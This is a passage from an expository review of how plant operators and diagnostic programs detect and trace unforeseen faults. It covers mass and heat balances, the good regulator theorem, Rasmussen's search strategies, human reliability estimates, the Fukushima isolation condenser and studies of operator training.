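- The outflow meter reads too low, and 9.5 kg/s is leaving.
- The level gauge is wrong, and the tank really is gaining 2 kg/s.

The operator can tell a leak from a faulty inflow meter by checking a second constraint, the heat balance. Suppose the water enters at 10 °C, the heater keeps the tank at a steady 40 °C, and losses through the tank walls are ignored. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kJ. If 10 kg/s is really entering, the heater must supply 10 × 4.2 × 30 = 1,260 kW. If only 8.5 kg/s is entering, it must supply 1,071 kW.

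A leak in the tank does not affect this calculation, because the escaping water is already at 40 °C and the remaining water stays at that temperature. If the heater is drawing 1,260 kW, the inflow meter is right and the operator has to look elsewhere for the fault. If it is drawing 1,071 kW, less water is reaching the tank than the meter indicates. Either the meter is faulty or the pipe is leaking between the meter and the tank, and someone has to inspect the pipe to find out which.

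The other two instruments need separate checks. The operator can compare the outflow meter with another meter where the users receive the water, and the level gauge with the pressure at the floor of the tank, which rises with the depth of the water.

| Fault | Mass balance | Heat balance | Outflow meter and users' meter | Level gauge and floor pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tank leaks | Broken | Holds | Agree | Agree |
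| Inflow meter reads high | Broken | Broken | Agree | Agree |
| Outflow meter reads low | Broken | Holds | Disagree | Agree |
| Level gauge is wrong | Broken | Holds | Agree | Disagree |

Each suspect instrument appears in two relations, so a bad one breaks both, while a leak in the tank breaks only the mass balance. This test works if there is one fault at a time. A leak together with a bad inflow meter would break the same relations as the bad meter alone, although the sizes of the residuals might distinguish the two cases.

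If the heater has no power meter, the mass balance still gives a residual of 1.5 kg/s, so the operator knows there is a fault. But the operator cannot check the heat balance, and so cannot tell a leaking tank from a faulty inflow meter.

If the plant has no outflow reading at all, the operator is worse off. With 10 kg/s flowing in, a gain of 0.5 kg/s is consistent with 9.5 kg/s leaving through the outlet and no leak, or with 8 kg/s leaving through the outlet and 1.5 kg/s through a crack. The operator cannot calculate a residual to tell these cases apart, so the leak can go unnoticed until it has some other effect.

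In the tank example, operators can detect a fault by seeing that a constraint has broken. To diagnose it, they also need other constraints that share variables with the broken one, which in practice means more instruments than the plant needs for normal running. Vicente and Rasmussen write as if operators could diagnose the fault directly from the broken constraint. Control engineers have built automatic systems that calculate residuals and diagnose faults from them. Vicente and Rasmussen wanted displays that give operators the same information and leave the diagnosis to them.

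### Requisite variety and the good regulator theorem

Vicente and Rasmussen also supported their approach with two results associated with W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

Suppose that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if a controller responds to them in the same way. By Ashby's **law of requisite variety**, the number of outcomes then cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. A controller that faces 12 disturbances with 4 responses must use the same response for at least 3 of them, so it gets at least 3 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, it needs 12 responses.

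Vicente and Rasmussen conclude from the law of requisite variety that nobody can design away the complexity of a plant, so the designer, the machine or the operator has to deal with it. In an unanticipated event, most of that work falls to the operators. Their reading of the law is fair, but the law requires only that a controller have enough responses and choose the right one. A long enough list of rules would satisfy it, even if the controller understood nothing.

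The other result is the **good regulator theorem**, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). People often quote the title as though it were the theorem, but Conant and Ashby proved something narrower.

Conant and Ashby consider a system whose possible states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator responds to each state, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They count a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome, measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero when the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes become more numerous and more evenly likely. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to a given state in the same way.

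The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, which lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability to the response with the likelier outcome would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower the entropy, which is impossible. All the responses used in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so one can keep any one of them and drop the rest. Doing this for every state leaves a fixed table with one response for each state.

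Conant and Ashby call this table a model because it maps the system's states to the regulator's actions. An operator who opens the inlet when a tank is low, closes it when the tank is high and otherwise leaves it alone has a model in this weak sense, but may not know where the water comes from. In Rasmussen's terms, this is rule-based behavior. The theorem therefore cannot show that operators need a functional model.

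Conant and Ashby's theorem also offers the least help with unanticipated events, when operators need it most. It assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay constant, and Conant and Ashby extend it only to cases where those probabilities change slowly. An unanticipated event is usually a sudden change to a state for which the regulator's table has no response.

Even the word "every" in the title goes too far. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismiss these as "unnecessarily complex." They also go far beyond their proof when they conclude that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment.

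Conant and Ashby call a regulator "good" if it keeps the outcome regular, whether or not the outcome is desirable. In the discussion of *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 blog post by John Wentworth, one reader imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that fights the garbage gets mixed results, while one that does nothing gets filthy streets every time. The idle regulator produces lower entropy, so it counts as the good one. Wentworth objected mainly to Conant and Ashby's claim that making a model is necessary, since people usually use "making a model" to mean reconstructing a system's variables.

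People still cite the paper widely and use it to support much larger claims. Vicente and Rasmussen write that a good controller must be or possess a model of what it controls, and use this to argue that a plant's operators and machines must together embody its constraints. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious. They reason that anything able to regulate its surroundings must contain a model of them. The paper objects that the same argument would apply to a thermostat. The theorem is also a poor guide to neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out.

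Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that does apply to every regulator. If something keeps a system within an acceptable set of states, an observer can interpret that thing as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as new information arrives. The beliefs may be trivial. The theorem covers a detective whose beliefs change with the evidence, but also a doorstop, which can be credited with the unchanging belief that the door is in an acceptable position. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator must begin by building a model.

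The case for a functional model rests on the argument about constraints, which concerns detecting a change in a system. It does not need the theorem or any other claim about controllers in general. Separately from the proof, Conant and Ashby make a useful point about prediction. They distinguish regulators that respond to an error from regulators that respond to its cause. When a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air, for example, its nervous system senses the cold at the skin and generates heat before the blood has cooled. A regulator that responds only to the error can never remove it completely, because it needs some error to act on.

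### What the model must let its holder do

The word "model" needs a stricter test if a doorstop and a set of three rules can both count as having one. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) proposes that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behavior. Combining this test with Rasmussen's levels and the argument about constraints gives four things that a functional model must let its holder do, though none of these works sets out the list in this form.

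- *Predict normal behavior in new conditions.* If the tank's users ask for 14 kg/s, more than it has ever supplied, an operator who knows the mass balance can work out that with 10 kg/s coming in the tank will lose 4 kg/s. An operator who only knows where the needles usually point has nothing to go on.
- *Notice a fault that is on nobody's list.* The operator has to know what the readings should be, and must have readings for every variable in the relation.
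- *Locate the cause.* This takes other relations that share variables with the broken one. It also takes knowledge of the equipment, since the mass balance can reveal that water is missing but not which weld is likely to crack.
- *Foresee the effect of an intervention.* Suppose the operator decides to make up for a leak of 1.5 kg/s by raising the inflow from 10 to 11.5 kg/s. This replaces the lost water, but if the heater stays at 1,260 kW, the tank will drift from 40 °C down to about 36 °C. In DURESS the extra water may also come at the expense of the other reservoir.

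## How people trace an unfamiliar fault, and how often they succeed

An operator with a good functional model still has to decide where to look first, what to compare each reading with, and when to give up on an idea. To learn how people make these choices, Rasmussen recorded them talking aloud during real work.

Rasmussen and his colleagues first recorded control room operators during start-ups of thermal power stations. The operators seldom read out a number unless they had a target to compare it with. Mostly they reported the plant's state and what they would do next, and they seemed simply to know where to look. They explained their reasoning in detail only when something unfamiliar came up, which happened too rarely to give Rasmussen as much material as he had hoped for. He therefore turned to electronics technicians, who diagnose faults every day.

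### Forty repairs in a workshop

In *Mental Procedures in Real-Life Tasks* (1974), Rasmussen and Jensen analyzed in detail 40 recordings of maintenance technicians who talked as they looked for faults in electronic instruments.

In ordinary workshop conditions, the technicians took one reading after another along the signal's route and judged each by itself. This was simpler than the method an engineer might expect, which is to study the symptoms, work out which defect could produce them and then confirm it. The technicians relied on a rough mental map of the routes that signals usually take through electronic equipment, with convenient places to measure and the values to expect there. Because the map described electronic equipment in general, a technician could use it without knowing much about the particular instrument.

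Suppose a signal enters a series of eight stages correctly but comes out distorted. A technician can measure it after the fourth stage. If it is normal there, the fault lies in the last four stages, and if not, in the first four. Two more measurements, each at the midpoint of the remaining stages, identify the faulty one. The technician has to know what the signal should look like at each point, but not how any stage works or what has gone wrong inside it.

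The technicians kept to their familiar search even when thinking carefully about the readings they already had would have offered a shortcut. Rasmussen concluded that they did not choose this method consciously, and that one familiar routine led to the next "according to the law of least resistance." The habit was reasonable, since taking a reading at a workbench takes a few seconds and thinking takes effort. When readings were unpleasant or risky to take, technicians in the recordings instead reasoned carefully about how the instrument worked.

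So the technicians could reason from a functional model, but whether they did depended on the working conditions. Rasmussen thought the same was true of process plants, and that the problem there was usually whether operators would reason as the situation required, and less often whether they could.

Diagnosis is easier in a workshop than in a plant, partly because an instrument on a bench does not get worse while the technician thinks. Abbott (1991), in *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Physical Systems in Operation*, a doctoral thesis on aircraft faults published by NASA, separates maintenance from what she calls operative diagnosis, in which the system has to keep running. The effects of the fault are still spreading, and the crew can make few extra tests. The crew also need to know where the effects are going as well as where they started. If an engine fails, for example, the electrical generator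 it drives will stop, although the generator itself is sound. A mechanic can ignore the generator, but the pilots have to make up for the lost power.

### Searching the system or searching a list

Rasmussen later divided methods of diagnosis into topographic and symptomatic search.

In **topographic search**, a person compares one part of the system after another with its normal state until they find a mismatch, which shows where the fault is. The technicians in the workshop worked this way.

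In **symptomatic search**, a person starts from the symptoms and looks for a fault that would produce them. Rasmussen described three ways to do this. In *pattern recognition*, the person sees at once that the readings resemble those of a fault they have met before. With a *decision table*, they compare the readings one by one with a list of faults and their symptoms. In *hypothesis and test*, they think of a possible fault, use a functional model to work out what readings it would cause, and compare these with the actual readings.

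| Method | What the person needs to know | What happens with a new fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topographic search | Normal readings at many points, and how the parts connect | It still works, but gives the location of the fault and not its cause |
| Pattern recognition | What the same fault looked like before | The person recognizes nothing, or recognizes the wrong fault |
| Decision table | A list of faults and symptoms that somebody prepared in advance | No row fits, or the wrong row does |
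| Hypothesis and test | A functional model, and some idea of how parts can fail | It works if the person thinks of the right fault |

A decision table can lead to the wrong diagnosis when the actual fault is not listed in it. Suppose an operator of the heated tank has a table of four faults: a leaking tank, an inflow meter that reads high, an outflow meter that reads low, and a faulty level gauge. The mass and heat balances both fail, while the other checks agree. Only the inflow meter fault matches this pattern, so the operator replaces the meter. But a leak in the pipe between the meter and the tank, which is not in the table, would upset the same checks. If that leak is the actual fault, the operator has replaced a working meter and the pipe is still leaking.

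Designers of diagnostic software face the same difficulty. Stanley (2010), in *Model Completeness Assumptions*, notes that software with a model of normal operation can often detect an unlisted fault, but will name the wrong cause if it must choose from a list. Software that assumes a single fault tends to show a large mismatch between the symptoms it predicts and those it observes. Software that allows several faults at once may find a combination of minor ones that matches every symptom and is still wrong. In Stanley's view, an ideal system would recognize when no known fault explains the symptoms. Human diagnosticians need the same ability, but lose it when they apply the strong-but-wrong rules that Reason described.

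Topographic search doesn't need the list, but it has drawbacks. The person checks only whether each reading is normal, which ignores much of the information in it, so they need many readings. They also need to know which values are normal at the time, because a plant's normal values during startup differ from those at full power. Feedback makes the search harder. If the output of the last stage returns to the first, one bad stage makes every stage look bad, and the person has to break the loop or reason about it.

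One approach is to judge a plant by a standard of normality that holds in every operating state. *The use of mass and energy balances for observation in process plant diagnosis*, an interim report from Denmark, proposes using the conservation laws to build a picture of a plant's flows. The method is meant to cover unforeseen failures, simultaneous failures, and failures partway through a sequence of operations.

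Hypothesis and test can go further than topographic search because it can explain the fault. It is also the most demanding strategy, since the person has to imagine the fault, simulate its effects mentally, and remember which ideas the readings have already ruled out. Rasmussen found that people used different mental models to locate a fault and to test a hypothesis. To locate a fault, they used a set of readings that belong together in a typical state, such as normal operation. To test a hypothesis or predict what the system would do, they used a functional model with rules that relate one quantity to another. A person can use the first model to narrow down the area and the second to explain the fault.

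### A program that needs no list of faults

Randall Davis's *Reasoning from First Principles in Electronic Troubleshooting* (1983) presents a program that troubleshoots circuits using a description of how the parts connect and a rule for what each part does when it works properly.

A small circuit can show the method. It has three multipliers, each of which receives the numbers 2 and 3 and should put out 6. Adder A adds the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and adder B adds the outputs of multipliers 2 and 3. Both adders should give 12. Adder B does, but adder A gives 10.

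The program first traces back from the wrong answer. Only adder A, multiplier 1 and multiplier 2 can affect it. The program then takes each suspect in turn, drops the rule for that part, keeps all the other rules, and checks whether the readings still contradict one another:

- *Adder A.* If it may do anything at all, it can receive 6 and 6 and put out 10. There is no contradiction, so it remains a suspect.
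- *Multiplier 1.* If adder A is healthy, multiplier 1 must be putting out 4, since 4 + 6 = 10. Nothing contradicts this, so it also remains a suspect.
- *Multiplier 2.* To explain adder A's answer it would have to put out 4. To explain adder B's answer it would have to put out 6. It cannot do both, so the program clears it.

One measurement on the wire between multiplier 1 and adder A now identifies the faulty component. A value of 4 means the multiplier is faulty, and 6 means the adder is.

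The program needed no information about how a multiplier can break. It treats a part as faulty if its behavior differs from what its rule predicts, so a burnt-out transistor, a wrong chip and a defect nobody has ever seen all count as faults. It also works out what the faulty part is doing, in this case producing 4 instead of 6, to help a repairer look for the cause.

The program cleared multiplier 2 by assuming there was only one fault. The adders would also give 10 and 12 if multiplier 2 were putting out 4 and multiplier 3 were putting out 8. The program also assumed that the circuit was wired as the diagram showed. If a drop of solder joins two neighboring pins on a chip, every part is still healthy, but the program may find that suspending any one of them leaves a contradiction.

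Davis dealt with this by putting the assumptions in order. The program starts with the simplest ones, and when every suspect leads to a contradiction, it drops an assumption and tries again. To look for a solder bridge, it needs a description of the circuit's physical layout as well as its function, because wires that are far apart in the circuit diagram can connect to adjacent pins on the chip. In the abstraction hierarchy, a solder bridge creates a connection at the level of physical form that does not exist at the levels above it.

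This method suits digital circuits well because each part follows an exact rule and a person can usually measure its output directly. It is harder to apply to an aircraft engine. Abbott gives the example of a turbine blade that breaks off. Nobody can predict how the blade will bounce around or what else it will hit, so one kind of fault can produce many different sets of symptoms, and the number of sets grows as an engineer describes the fault more precisely. Sensor readings can also be inconclusive, because a normal reading from a fuel temperature sensor does not prove that the fuel line it sits on is sound.

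Abbott's program, Draphys, gets around this by using a coarser description when it needs one. It first looks for a specific known fault. If none fits, it identifies only which part has stopped working properly and which other parts that would affect. This answer is less precise but covers faults nobody has listed. Draphys also distinguishes effects that spread because one part depends on another from effects that spread by physical damage, as when a loose blade hits something that has no functional link with the turbine. Abbott tried it on eight accident cases, which included fan failures, a bearing failure, an engine that had taken in a great deal of water, and an engine that had come off the aircraft. She left intermittent faults and design errors as open problems.

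Neither program diagnoses faults the way a person does. Both can track several possible causes at once and check each against every reading, which people find difficult.

### Where human reasoning goes wrong

In Rasmussen's recordings, people set out their reasoning step by step only when they recognized that something was uncertain or ambiguous. Otherwise they skipped ahead, or accepted a description of the plant's state and stopped there. A wrong diagnosis can therefore end the search if it seems definite enough.

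The psychologist David Woods found strong evidence of this in simulated nuclear emergencies, in a study Reason describes in *Human Error*. Woods analyzed 99 runs in which 23 experienced crews dealt with eight kinds of event. The crews caught about half of their errors of execution, such as operating the wrong control, but none of their errors of diagnosis. Those were noticed only when someone else took a fresh look at the situation.

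Someone who turns the wrong switch can compare the result with what they intended, but someone who has misunderstood the state of the plant judges each new reading by that same misunderstanding. Woods and the Belgian psychologist Véronique De Keyser later described several forms of this fixation. People may hold on to one explanation and fit everything to it, consider many explanations but never the right one, or go on believing that nothing is seriously wrong.

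The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied how people manage systems they only partly understand, and collected the results in *The Logic of Failure* (1989). In one simulation, he gave twelve people dictatorial powers over Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa, and asked them to improve life for its inhabitants. They could order irrigation, fertilizer, better medical care and much else at six points over ten simulated years. At first, most participants increased the food supply and reduced deaths, and the population rose. But the population then outgrew the food supply, which led to famine in most runs.

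Each of the participants' measures worked as intended, but they overlooked how the measures affected one another over time. Dörner also found that they spent much of the first session asking questions and thinking, but less and less of the later ones, when they mostly made decisions. He called some of this behavior ballistic because people gave an order and then, like a gunner who has fired a cannonball, did not try to steer what followed. People who do not check the effect of an action cannot learn from it that their model is wrong.

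In a larger simulation, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modeled with some 2,000 variables. The results varied widely, and intelligence test scores did not predict them. The successful mayors made more decisions, asked more often why things happened, and treated their ideas as guesses to test. The others moved from one subject to another when they met difficulties, or accepted their first explanation as fact.

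Dörner's cold-store experiment is closest to the work of an operator. The automatic temperature control in a supermarket's storeroom has broken down, and the participant has to hold the temperature steady with a dial. The temperature responds to the dial only after a delay. Many people turned the dial, saw no change, turned it further, and then found that the temperature had swung far past the target. Some developed strange theories, such as that odd and even settings had different effects. They had observed the system many times, but the observations made little sense to them because their model of it didn't include a delay.

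These experiments are limited evidence about control rooms. The participants were often students new to the system, and they had to manage it rather than find a particular fault. Training may also make a difference, since Dörner reports that experienced managers did better than students in one comparison. Still, a trained operator facing an unanticipated event is much like a newcomer to the cold store, because both must act on an incomplete model of the system and see the effects of their actions late.

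### Estimating the chance of failure

Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident need to estimate the chance that the crew will fail to act in time. In 1984 Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic produced a method for the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body. The method, called the **Human Cognitive Reliability correlation**, is based on Rasmussen's three levels.

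An analyst first decides whether a task is skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based, then estimates the median time that crews take over it. Each level has its own curve, which gives the probability that a crew will still not have responded after a certain time. If *t* is the time available and *m* the median, the formula is

P = exp{−[(t/m − a) / b]^c}

where *a*, *b* and *c* are fixed numbers for each level. Suppose the median response takes 10 minutes and the crew has 30 minutes, so that t/m = 3. For knowledge-based behavior, (3 − 0.5) / 0.791 = 3.16. Raised to the power 0.8, this is 2.51, and exp(−2.51) = 0.081. The other levels follow in the same way:

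| Level | a | b | c | 15 minutes available | 30 minutes available | 60 minutes available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.00034 | Under one in a billion |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.031 | 0.0007 |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.081 | 0.009 |

The chance that a crew has not responded within half an hour is about 1 in 3,000 for a skill-based task, 1 in 32 for a rule-based one and 1 in 12 (8%) for a knowledge-based one. The example gives all three tasks the same median response time, which tends to make the knowledge-based figure too low, because a crew that has to reason will normally take longer. The method also increases the median to account for stress, inexperience or a poor control panel. For a well-trained crew in a potential emergency, it multiplies the median by 1.28, which raises the knowledge-based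 figure from 8% to 14%.

The figures are less exact than they look. Analysts choose a task's level by judgment, and choosing the wrong one can change the answer by a factor of about 240. Very often they estimate the median by judgment too. No experiment could support a probability below one in a billion for a human action. The most serious limitation for unfamiliar faults is that the curves cover only crews who do not respond in time. The analyst has to estimate separately the risk that a crew responds promptly to the wrong diagnosis.

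The Electric Power Research Institute then tested the correlation in the Operator Reliability Experiments, in which licensed crews handled simulated emergencies in the training simulators of several American plants. The logarithms of the crews' response times roughly followed a bell curve, but dividing the tasks into skill, rule and knowledge did not account for the differences between the curves. The relation between the cue and the action mattered more, for example whether crews had to act as soon as an alarm sounded or could watch a quantity approach a limit and prepare.

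The revised method dropped the three levels. It uses the median and a measure of spread, σ, taken from the simulator data:

P = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and σ ranges from about 0.4 to about 0.8. If the median response time is 10 minutes and 30 minutes are available, the chance of no response in that time is 0.3% when σ is 0.4 and 8.5% when σ is 0.8.

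This result is evidence against using Rasmussen's levels to predict response times in a simulator. It is weak evidence about knowledge-based behavior, because the crews had emergency procedures for the events they faced and mostly followed them. The experiments showed little about what happens when no procedure fits.

To estimate how often people fail at unfamiliar tasks, analysts often use the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British ergonomist J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s. HEART assigns each task to a general type with its own failure probability. The probability is 0.55, with a range from 0.35 to 0.97, for a totally unfamiliar task that people perform at speed with no real idea of the likely consequences. It is 0.0004 for a completely familiar, highly practiced routine task.

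Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's handbook for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1983) gives a far more optimistic estimate, a probability of about 0.001 that a control-room crew will still not have diagnosed an abnormal event 30 minutes after the alarm. The published failure probabilities for a crew with half an hour to diagnose a fault are therefore 0.001, 0.081 and 0.55. The three do not describe exactly the same task, but an analyst could defend using any of them for an event that nobody had foreseen.

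Much of this is expert judgment, including all of Swain and Guttmann's diagnosis curve. Williams drew the HEART values from published research on human performance, but he had to decide how to combine very different experiments, and the rate of 55 failures in 100 unfamiliar emergencies was never observed in crews. The Human Cognitive Reliability curves started from simulator data, but analysts use judgment to choose the level, the median and the adjustments. The spreads from the Operator Reliability Experiments were measured, but in crews who had a procedure.

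The failure rate for unanticipated events may be impossible to measure. Experimenters who stage a fault in a simulator have foreseen it, so at best they can choose one that the crew has not. Real cases are few and differ from one another. HEART's 0.55 is best read as a rough sign that people often fail at such tasks.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The *Interim Report* (2011) of the government's Investigation Committee on the accident describes what people at the site believed about one piece of equipment in Unit 1, and why.

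The isolation condenser cools the reactor after a shutdown. Steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a large tank of cold water, condenses, and runs back to the reactor by gravity. The tank water slowly boils away and its steam escapes through the outside wall. The condenser has no pump, so it can cool the reactor for hours without electricity, as long as its valves are open. Unit 1 had two of these condensers, each with two valves inside the reactor's containment and two outside it.

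Both condensers started automatically a few minutes after the earthquake. The operators soon stopped them because the reactor was cooling faster than the procedure allowed. They then controlled the pressure by opening and closing a valve on one condenser. That valve was already closed when the tsunami flooded the site's electrical equipment at about 3:37 p.m., and the lamps that showed the valves' positions went dark.

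The flood also cut power to the circuit that detects a broken condenser pipe. The designers had made a loss of this power close all the valves, just as a broken pipe would. Whatever power remained for the valve motors would then have driven them at least partly shut. This cut off the only cooling system in operation, though the precaution makes sense when a pipe might have burst.

The managers in the site's emergency center and at company headquarters in Tokyo assumed that the condenser was working. This was reasonable, since it had started, it needed no pump, and nobody had reported that it had stopped. However, their model included how the condenser removes heat but not how its valves behave when the control power fails.

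Evidence that the condenser had stopped soon arrived. At about 4:40 p.m. a water-level gauge in the control room briefly started working again and showed the level in the reactor falling. Soon after 5 p.m., engineers in the emergency center estimated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel in about an hour. A working condenser should have prevented that. The falling level was in effect a large residual, but nobody at the center concluded that the condenser had stopped.

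The operators in the control room came closer to finding the fault. At 6:18 p.m. some of the lamps lit up again and showed that the outer valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam rise outside the building, but it soon stopped. The inner valves might have been closed, so that hardly any steam was reaching the tubes. Or the tank might have run out of water, in which case the tubes might break and release radioactive steam. The operators feared that the tank was empty, and at 6:25 they closed one of the valves again. An inspection that October found the tank still about 65% full.

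The operators' doubts did not reach the emergency center, which continued to believe that the condenser was running. At 9:19 p.m. another reading, which showed water 20 centimeters above the top of the fuel, seemed to support this belief. The gauge was wrong, probably because heat had boiled away water in the column it used as its reference. The site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, did not conclude that the condenser was not working until shortly before midnight, when a reading showed very high pressure in the containment. According to later computer analyses, fuel damage had begun in the early evening.

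The committee found that none of the operators on duty had ever run the condenser in a real event, and that people at the site and at headquarters did not understand it well enough, including how its valves closed when power was lost. A correct diagnosis at 5 p.m. would have given the site several more hours to treat Unit 1 as a reactor without cooling and to focus on getting water into it by other means, though it would not have reopened the inner valves, which had no power. It is uncertain whether the extra time would have saved the fuel.

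## Does teaching operators how a system works help with new faults?

The Fukushima committee found that people at the site did not understand the isolation condenser well enough. An obvious remedy is to teach operators how their equipment works. Rasmussen's framework gives a reason to expect that operators taught this way should handle new faults better than operators taught procedures, because they can reason about faults that a procedure's author did not anticipate. The procedure group might do better on familiar faults, since following a rule is quicker than reasoning.

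Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this prediction in much the same way. They teach the principles of a system to some newcomers and teach others what to do when something goes wrong, then give everyone the same faults, including some not covered in training. Several researchers found that learning the principles made no difference, while others found that it helped with new faults but made people worse at something else.

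### Early results against teaching theory

Crossman and Cooke (1974) asked people to heat a beaker of water to a chosen temperature and hold it there. This is harder than it sounds because the water responds slowly to the heater, as the cold store did in Dörner's experiment. In *Process*, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) describe how a growing body of research on slow-responding systems followed this study. Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan (1977) compared ways of training people to diagnose plant failures from a control panel.

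*Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) cites both experiments as evidence against teaching theory. People told what to do performed no worse, and sometimes better, than people taught the system's principles, on new faults as well as familiar ones. The evidence on new faults must come mainly from the 1977 experiment, because heating water is a control task, not a diagnostic one.

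Morris and Rouse (1985), in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, tested the prediction more directly. They used PLANT, a computer simulation in which fluid flows through a series of tanks connected by valves. The operator tries to produce as much as possible while valves and other parts fail. Morris and Rouse gave everyone minimal instructions and then divided them into four groups:

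- one group received nothing more
- one also received procedures, which were guidelines for running the plant
- one also learned principles, meaning how the plant's variables affect one another over time
- one received both the procedures and the principles

A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things. But the instructions had no effect on how much people produced or on how well they diagnosed unfamiliar failures, though the two groups with procedures kept the plant steadier.

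Morris's doctoral thesis, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983), appears to describe the same experiment. Morris adds that the group with both kinds of instruction also learned how the principles and procedures were related. She recommended putting effort into good procedures, being judicious about including theory in training, and helping operators use the knowledge they already have.

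Jelsma and Bijlstra wrote in 1990 that the available evidence suggested traditional operator training gave too much weight to theory. They wanted training to focus on what operators may actually have to do.

These results are weaker than they first appear. A finding of no difference between two groups may mean that the training had no effect, or that the experiment was too small or too easy to reveal one. The meaning of "procedures" also varies between studies, and in some the procedures contained a good deal of theory.

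### Rules with theory built in

Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, describes the kind of diagnostic rule that he and his colleagues taught. Shepherd was the lead author of the 1977 experiment, and the later rules come from a training method that he and others published in 1981 for a large chemical process. A trainee learns five to ten rules of thumb, for example:

- *Location.* Look over the panel to see where the disturbance probably started. If the plant is not under pressure and does not recycle material, this will be close to the abnormal reading that is furthest upstream.
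- *Control.* Check whether the automatic control in that area is working properly.
- *Obstruction.* If it is, and a vessel's level is high while the flow out of it is low, something is blocking the outlet.

None of these is a procedure for a particular fault. The location rule is a form of topographic search, and the obstruction rule is a mass balance stated in words. The obstruction rule applies whether the cause is a stuck valve, a plug of frozen liquid or a glove dropped into the vessel, so it can help with a blockage that nobody has foreseen.

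Trainees also need some understanding of the plant to use the rules. Shepherd points out that the location rule makes sense only to someone who knows how material and information flow through the plant, so his trainees first learned how a control loop works and how the units connect. If the 1977 rules were similar, that experiment compared an explanation of how the plant works with conclusions already drawn from such an explanation, and it is not surprising that the conclusions were at least as useful.

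Shepherd argues that instructors should monitor how trainees diagnose faults as well as how many they get right. Trainees who apply the rules can diagnose faults they have never seen, but those who learn to recognize patterns on the panel cannot. The two groups may score equally well on the faults they practiced, so the instructor hides each reading until the trainee asks for it. The instructor can then tell from the requests whether the trainee is working through the rules.

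Patrick and Haines (1988) compared rules and explanations again, and this time the result favored explanations. One group learned a "technical story" about how the components of a simulated chemical plant work, and the other learned a set of diagnostic heuristics. Both groups improved on the faults they had practiced. The group with the technical story did better on new faults from the same categories as the practiced ones, but neither group succeeded on new faults from other categories.

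The second result matters more for unanticipated events. A trained person can approach a new fault in a known category, such as a valve sticking in a different pipe, as a variation on something familiar. A fault from an unknown category is much closer to what the operators at Three Mile Island and Fukushima faced, and the explanation did not help with this kind of fault either.

### Running a spacecraft's air supply

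The most detailed evidence comes from the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a computer simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft breathable. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within limits, and these quantities affect one another. The operator watches for faults, diagnoses them, orders repairs and takes manual control when necessary. Each repair takes a minute, and the simulation does not indicate whether the diagnosis was right, so the operator has to check. The operator also has two less important tasks, acknowledging alarms and recording the level of the oxygen tanks every three minutes.

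Sauer, Hockey and Wastell taught CAMS to 25 people from the University of Hull, mostly engineers and chemists, selected to match the basic criteria for trainee astronauts. Everyone had about six hours of training, practiced the same faults and could consult the same fault-finding guide. The procedure group learned to follow the steps in the guide. If they asked how the subsystems affected one another, the instructor told them that following the procedures was the most efficient way to manage the system. The system group had to predict the symptoms of each fault before seeing them and explain them afterwards, and the instructor challenged explanations that did not fit.

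The test included three kinds of fault. Practiced faults, such as a leak in the oxygen valve, had come up in training. New faults, such as a blockage in the same valve, were of the same general type but had not been practiced. In a control panel failure, a component broke, the panel that would normally deal with it stopped working, and no repair was possible. For example, the cooler might fail along with the temperature panel. The operator could still cool the cabin by letting in more liquid nitrogen, but only if they knew that nitrogen lowers the temperature as it enters.

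Eight months later, with no practice in between, the researchers retested the 17 people who could return. Seven had learned the system and ten had learned procedures. The table gives the percentage of time that the five quantities were outside their limits, so lower is better.

| Kind of fault | System group, after training | Procedure group, after training | System group, 8 months later | Procedure group, 8 months later |
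| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practiced | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New, but of a practiced type | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Control panel failure | 12.4 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Straight after training, the procedure group did better on practiced faults and the system group did better on the other two kinds, as Rasmussen's framework predicts. But these differences were small enough to have arisen by chance. The system group misdiagnosed 17.2% of faults at the first attempt, against 14.2% for the procedure group, but this difference was not significant either.

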